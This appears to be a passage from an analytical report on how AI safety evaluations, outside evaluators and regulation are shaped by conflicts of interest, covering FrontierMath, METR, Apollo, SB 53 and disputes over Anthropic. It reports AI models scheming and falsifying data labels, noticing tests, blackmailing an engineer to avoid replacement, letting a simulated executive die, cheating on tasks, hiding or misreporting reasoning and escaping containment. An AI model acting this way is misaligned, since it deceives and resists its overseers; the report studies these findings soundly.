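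Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, including system cards, and from a survey that five of them answered. A low grade could therefore mean that a company is careless or just that it publishes little. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see where they disagreed.

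The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey.

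These two indicators can't have affected the scores much. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights each could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60). That is enough to swap the ranks of Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, but not to change any other company's rank.

The choice of areas matters more. A sixth of the overall score comes from "existential safety", or preparing for AI that could match or exceed people, and no company scored above a D+ on it. Someone who thinks such AI is far off, or who worries more about bias and privacy, would reasonably design a different index.

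### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires some AI companies to publish safety reports. Its fullest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model above that computing threshold by the time they release it. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

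Companies may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban should deter outright lies, but it would be hard to use against a company that put an accurate but alarming result on page 150 of a report, or one that honestly believed the results of its weak tests. The law doesn't require a company to list tests it tried and dropped.

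California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and bars misleading statements. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Life Institute lists a third state law, Illinois's SB 315.

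The European Union relies more on confidential reports to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on their most powerful models. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards out of the summary.

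Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models for breaking the rules or giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

Enforcement is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law. Companies write the frameworks they are held to, and violations are harder to prove when a framework is vague.

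The EU's approach is closer to drug regulation, because the AI Office can compare a company's full report with its public summary. But the office must protect trade secrets, so outside researchers may never be able to make that comparison.

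## Outside evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Readers who don't trust a company's own safety report may look for an evaluation by a third party. But the evaluator needs access to the company's model, and before release the company decides who gets access, for how long and on what terms. Sometimes the company also pays for the tests.

### The mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but it shows how such terms can mislead people. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email one another about the problems, so that no answers would leak to AI companies. Existing models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced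 that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% (Fortune, 2025).

That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support". Many of the mathematicians learned only in January, from a contractor's online complaint, that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, people read about FrontierMath as an independent test without knowing that OpenAI, one of the companies being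 tested, owned the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that Epoch should have bargained harder. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch later wrote that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if Epoch could say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". In that case, the contract explains why the public didn't know, but Epoch was responsible for not telling many of its own contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

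Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access raised o3's score. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and one of its researchers said it had not used them to guide o3's development. But a company can gain from seeing a test without training on it. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of 250 problems on average. Luck typically moves a version's score by about 2.5 percentage points. If the company picks the version with the highest score, it can announce about 25%, although that version is no better than the rest.

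Epoch's safeguard was a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other 250, its developer's access had probably helped. In his apology, Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it and could not yet vouch for OpenAI's figure. Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small advantage. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, only a gap of roughly 13 percentage points could be distinguished from chance.

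The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But it shows why people wanted a score that OpenAI hadn't produced itself.

Epoch has since promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors and their access to data from the start. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. Keeping the problems secret protects the test from leaks, but it also meant few outsiders could have found these errors sooner.

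In Epoch's defense, it had approached several other funders before OpenAI, so the alternative may have been no test at all.

### What three evaluators agree to

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are among the best-known organizations that test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities or behavior. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI agents. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

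| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the companies it tests | None, but free use of their models | Fees at market rates | Sometimes its costs |
| What the company may remove | Its own non-public information | Confidential information (in its current pilot with OpenAI) | Confidential business information |
| Where the findings appear | METR's own reports, among other places | Companies' system cards, with two reports of its own planned | Its own reports as well as the company's |

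METR is funded by donations and accepts none from employees of leading AI companies. Its earlier policy was less strict, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers. Free use of the companies' models is still worth a lot to METR. In a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model performed up to 59% better when it could process ten times as much text. An evaluator that gets this allowance from a company therefore depends on that company to be able to find dangerous abilities.

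In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed companies to approve its text. This time it needed their approval only to release their non-public information, and they saw a draft of the public report a week before publication.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR also had a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Those reasons would justify leaving out any claim, but METR gives the omissions as an example of how its need for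 good relations with companies affected its judgment. This suggests that it might have been less strict with flattering claims.

METR has also said that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, though a reader who sees its name in a system card could easily assume otherwise.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be paid like other professionals. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it promises never to accept a fee that depends on a test's result, and to keep staff with a financial interest in a company away from tests of that company's models. It also refuses grants and investments from the companies it tests.

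In January 2026 Apollo became a for-profit public benefit corporation. It raised money from investors and began to build software that monitors AI agents, planning to offer it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that it could not meet the demand for its work as a nonprofit. The change creates a new secondary interest, because a company whose model Apollo criticizes could also be a customer for its software. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves a board seat for someone who is independent of its funders and is allowed to put its mission first. Its first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

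SecureBio has rules that could help prevent a repeat of the problems with FrontierMath. It keeps some test questions entirely to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores, so a company can't work on the particular questions its model got wrong. Companies may not remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio also publishes its own account alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers can see if the company has quoted it out of context.

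Other evaluators accept tighter limits. The nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that its confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, but that it will not sign agreements that restrict it from commenting on public models.

### Three days with a model

Even an evaluator with full control over the text of its report can conclude little if it has little time for testing. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier OpenAI model. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, the low rates were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

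Apollo was right to be cautious, but the model's stated suspicion that it was being tested can't explain the whole drop in falsified labels. If the model voiced suspicion in half the runs and falsified labels only in the other half, the rate in those other runs would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of the earlier model's. The greater worry is that it may have suspected a test without writing that down, and three days is a short time to find out.

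Testing a finished model also misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems. That incident happened well before outsiders usually see a model, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work in-house with access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

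Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company tests its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any additional access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

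The last restriction matters most because OpenAI's internal models may be more capable than its public ones, so the public could learn least about the models that pose the greatest risk. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings and can act on them, but outside scientists can't check them.

Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, since one employee can be mistaken about a large company. The rule also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish employees' candid remarks, which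 are the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to tell readers when OpenAI's limits have affected their conclusions. This right is useful because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused a request can at least consider why.

OpenAI's terms fall short of the original promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Sam Altman had pledged. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in early December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

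Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of being bought by the company it tests gives an evaluator a much larger conflict of interest than a fee would.

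### Why an unpaid evaluator might still be mild

One reader of METR's report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. An evaluator that loses access to a company's models loses much of its work, even if the company wasn't paying it. The company loses less because it can ask another evaluator or publish only its own tests. Even California's SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluations.

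Industrial selection can work through access as well as grants, and it can bias the record even if every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and half are lenient. Strict evaluators find a serious problem in 40% of models, and lenient ones in 10%. A company drops any evaluator that reports a serious problem and picks a replacement at random. Strict evaluators will last 2.5 tests on average and lenient ones 10, so lenient evaluators will end up doing 80% of the tests. The share of tests in which evaluators report a serious problem will fall from 25% to 16%.

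There is no good evidence that AI companies drop evaluators for reporting unfavorable findings. Apollo reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and Anthropic brought Apollo back to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its list of tests includes no Anthropic model since. Either side could have had an ordinary reason, such as a lack of time. Letting companies choose their evaluators is a problem because outsiders can't tell an ordinary reason from a bad one.

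Evaluators also have reasons to be harsh. Many of them joined the field because AI frightens them, and many of their donors give for the same reason. Those donors might lose interest in an evaluator that never found anything wrong. An evaluator known for flattery would also be useless to companies, because its approval would convince nobody.

### What happened when someone else paid the auditor

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own inspectors, and economists have tested what happens when they don't. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent teams who measured again found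 that 59% did.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for being accurate. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

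This is strong evidence because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid. Repeat measurements may account for much of it. They are also the hardest part to copy in AI, where two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous and no instrument can settle the question.

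Credit rating agencies provide a simpler comparison, though not a randomized one. In 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging the investors who read its bond ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares its ratings with those that Moody's, which already charged issuers, gave to the same bonds. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterward, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

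Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but the law gives these auditors protections that AI evaluators lack. A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must have an audit, so it can't escape a strict auditor by going without one. If it changes auditors, it must tell the public within days and disclose any recent disagreements. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without telling the public.

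American law also bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Congress passed that rule after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. No such rule would stop Apollo from selling monitoring software to a company whose models it tests.

### Donors and governments

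Evaluators that refuse company money usually depend on a few rich donors, some of whom have ties to AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $13.2 million from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024 and $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has also supported Apollo, including with a $2,178,700 grant for general expenses.

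A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain if evaluators were gentle with Anthropic or hard on OpenAI. A donor has less influence than the company itself, because a donor can't cut off access to a model. These donors also funded AI safety work for years before their shares were worth much, and no public evidence shows that either has asked for a particular finding. Readers could still judge the conflict better if evaluators listed their main donors' holdings next to the donors' names. Epoch sets a partial example by disclosing that it invests some of its own funds in AI and chip companies.

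Government institutes have public money, but most also need the companies' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand an unreleased model. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the testing as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". The British government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives it a secondary interest. The institute's advantage is that it would keep its budget and staff if a company shut it out.

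The European Union is the exception. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses can be fined, so it can't easily punish a strict evaluator by withdrawing access.

### Proposed remedies and how far they have got

| Remedy | What it would prevent | In use for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | An evaluator depending on one company's fees | Partly, through donations, but no fund that companies must pay into |
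| Assigned evaluators | Companies picking lenient ones | No, except that the European Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Fixed levels of access | Companies rewarding or punishing evaluators with access | Only as voluntary standards |
| Guaranteed publication | Companies burying bad results | Partly, with exceptions for confidential information and some internal models |
| Disclosure of the terms | Readers mistaking a limited test for a full one | Yes, at several evaluators |

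Pooled funding would cost the companies little. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $17 million, nearly eight times that grant to Apollo. But pooling the money wouldn't solve the selection problem if companies still chose their evaluators. The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen.

SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, wrote AEF-1, a shared standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and openness. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it works under at OpenAI. Evaluators can cite the standard when a company offers less than the minimum, but the company can still find an evaluator that doesn't use it.

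The companies' own proposals are mostly about method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to report their tools, budgets and number of attempts, and to check whether a model cheated or noticed it was being tested. The advice is good, and some of it, such as the warning about weak elicitation, goes against OpenAI's interest. In one of the playbook's examples, METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

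The playbook does not cover who should pay evaluators, who should choose them or whether they may publish without the company's consent. The Frontier Model Forum, which the companies fund, has likewise treated outside assessment as an addition to companies' own testing. By November OpenAI had gone further for its own pilots. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. But OpenAI wrote those rules and can decline to renew the pilots when they end.

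## When warnings of danger serve the company: the dispute over Anthropic

Most of the companies described so far are suspected of hiding harm. Anthropic is too, but some critics also accuse it of exaggerating the danger of AI because fear is good for business. Both accusations start from the fact that Anthropic sells powerful models and benefits commercially from a reputation for handling them carefully.

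### The charge that Anthropic exaggerates

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulation to serve a company or industry instead of the public. According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarized the charge as saying that talk of AI safety is just a commercial tactic, and called it a convenient claim for people who want AI built fast.

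Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A warning about a model advertises its power. A model that can find a way into a bank's computers can also help the bank close the hole.
2. Warnings give a company a reputation for care, which attracts customers and staff.
3. Warnings may lead to rules that burden rivals more than the company itself.
4. The company runs the tests and decides which results to publish.
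5. Its alarming findings may therefore overstate the danger.

The claim about rules is the weakest. California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its most extensive requirements, so those requirements don't apply to the startups Sacks was worried about. Mid-sized rivals might have a stronger complaint. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

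A reputation for building dangerous models can also hurt a company's business. According to Simula, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user worldwide because of a US government directive that cited national security. Anthropic later released successors, but a company would not plan such a shutdown as advertising.

The rest of the argument is reasonable, but it shows only that Anthropic has a motive and an opportunity to exaggerate. Determining whether it has done so requires examining each finding separately.

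Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected the charge, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks, a venture capitalist, has his own interest in the dispute, since startups tend to gain from light regulation.

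OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in 2019. That February it announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce spam and fake news. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built a similar model.

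The fear about GPT-2 looks excessive now, but an honest mistake about a new technology is hard to tell from a publicity stunt. OpenAI sold no models at the time, so it had no customers to impress, though it needed investors and set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement. Amodei and Clark both worked there then, and Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

### The charge that Anthropic plays danger down

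On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

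The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. People who disagree this much are unlikely to share one hidden motive, although a few run AI companies that compete with Anthropic for customers or attention. Most have no inside knowledge of Anthropic's safety work, so the number of signers is better evidence about the company's reputation than about its models.

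The organizers chose the date deliberately. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) ties the statement to the share offering. The offering was a good time to get attention, and it was also when investors most needed to hear any criticism. The timing has no bearing on whether the criticism is correct.

Three leaders of the Future of Life Institute also signed the statement, although the institute's own index had ranked Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic's grade was only a C+ and the statement singles out the company for presenting itself as the safe one, without ranking it against others.

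The most concrete complaint concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company had promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organizers' charge that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A serious argument for dropping them is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise.

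The change also affects how much weight Anthropic's warnings deserve as evidence. While the promise stood, an alarming test result could have obliged the company to stop work, so publishing one could have seriously harmed its business. That risk is now smaller, so Anthropic has less reason to hide such a result, and readers have less reason to see its publication as a sacrifice.

Five days after the shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some employees feared that executives would put profit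 ahead of safety.

The report draws on many sources and describes specific fears, but the sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the tests. It also fits both accusations against Anthropic. Critics who think the company hides danger can point out that the public heard this from unnamed staff, while those who think it exaggerates danger can point out that OpenAI said GPT-2 was "too powerful to release."

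Some former allies are now openly hostile to Anthropic. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

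Anthropic told Nolan that it wants to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. It told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", citing a delay to the early training of a recent model to improve security. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that Amodei has also promised not to speed up training and deployment without enough confidence in the models' safety. The delay is better evidence than the promises, but how much better depends on how long it lasted and what it cost the company.

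Both accusations could be true at once. A company that sells its models as powerful and carefully made would like people to believe that AI in general is very dangerous, that its own models are very capable, and that its current products are under control. It might then overstate the general danger and its models' capabilities, and understate the danger of its current products. Published findings offer a way to test this.

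### An attack that outsiders could check

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

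HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognizing a hidden geometric pattern. Two Dutch cryptographers, Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the pattern would make an attack possible, and Mythos later found such a symmetry.

| Version of HAWK | Estimated work to break it before | After | Reduction in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a small practice target) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
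| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

The practice target became about 67 million (2^26) times easier to break. The two versions proposed for real use are still far too hard to break.

Anthropic released code that breaks the practice target in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on average on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the result very meaningful and noted that anyone can check such an attack by running the code.

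So Anthropic did not exaggerate the central finding, though its wording was a little generous in places. It wrote that the attack effectively cut HAWK's "key strength in half". That is right in the sense that users would need keys twice as large to be as safe as before, and HAWK's designers agreed that one important quantity had roughly halved. But a reader could easily think that the exponents in the table had halved, when they fell by 28% to 41%.

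Anthropic also wrote that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, was impressed but more measured, saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

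The same announcement included another result that sounded more frightening but had less substance. Mythos had made an attack on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack works only on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and it requires an impossible amount of data, so nobody can run it from start to finish. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Anthropic stated plainly that neither result affects any system in use, and a company trying to cause panic would probably have left that out.

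The finding was true, and it was also a good advertisement. The remaining worry is selective publication, because readers don't know how many ciphers Mythos attacked without success. Anthropic did mention small gains, of less than tenfold, against three other well-known algorithms. It also helped academics build a public test of 191 code-breaking tasks, so others can measure how often models fail.

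### The blackmail test

The dispute over Anthropic's best-known warning is mostly about its framing. In May 2025 the system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked at a fictional company and could read the company's email. It learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The testers had left it only two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer, and it usually chose blackmail.

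The next month Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) lists blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version of the test, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived" and said real situations usually offer better alternatives.

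Sacks later called the study irresponsible. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying the researchers had to rework the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". He added that a year later nobody had seen such behavior outside a test.

If his count is right, it greatly affects how to interpret the 96%. Suppose the researchers tried 200 versions of the scenario and only the last produced any blackmail. The average rate across all the versions would be about 0.5% (96% ÷ 200). The real average was probably higher, since early versions can fail for mundane reasons, such as a model overlooking the crucial email. Either way, 96% is the rate in a scenario that the researchers built to produce blackmail, and it doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in actual workplace use.

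But the study can show that blackmail is possible, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car at a speed few people drive. Anthropic published its code, so outsiders could confirm the models' behavior. Rare situations also matter in practice once millions of people use AI agents. Outside tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since broken into real computer systems, though that is not blackmail.

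The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a dramatic result comes from a member of its alignment team, who said that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" and that the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). There is nothing wrong with wanting to be understood, and a vivid example of a real danger is useful. But researchers who want a vivid result have an incentive to stop adjusting a test once they get one, which is design bias even if their motive is public safety.

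Researchers outside the White House also had doubts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into animals, and Summerfield and colleagues urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has little reason to dismiss the dangers of AI.

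It is harder to say whether the blackmail study helped or hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2025) recounts that the first headlines were about Claude and used phrases such as "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". The second report was more favorable to the company because it showed that competitors' models did the same.

A year later, Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the test. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behavior in similar situations reduced its misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, but adding the reasons for the good behavior reduced it to 3%. Anthropic warned that training a model on situations close to a test can improve its score without making it behave better elsewhere. Safety research should find faults, publish them and fix them, but doing so also gives Anthropic a strong selling point.

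### AI help and coding skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reported that AI coding help stops programmers from learning. Alex Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Judy Hanwen Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Anthropic earns money from AI that writes code, so this looks like a finding it would rather not publish.

Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

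The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been significantly faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints because they wanted to study how people learn Trio. This was sensible, but it made AI look less useful. The time limit did too, because it cut off four people without AI who would have taken longer, while everyone with AI finished. A company biasing the study's design to sell coding tools would have chosen differently.

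The study was also preregistered, including the rules for grading the quiz. Participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, not Claude, but this matters less because the effect is likely to be stronger with tools that do more of the work. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) says this of Anthropic's own Claude Code. The article also mentions that Claude Code has a learning mode, and that people who asked the AI to explain things did better on the quiz. Those people chose how to use the AI, so they may have been better learners to begin with.

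### Which interest does a finding go against?

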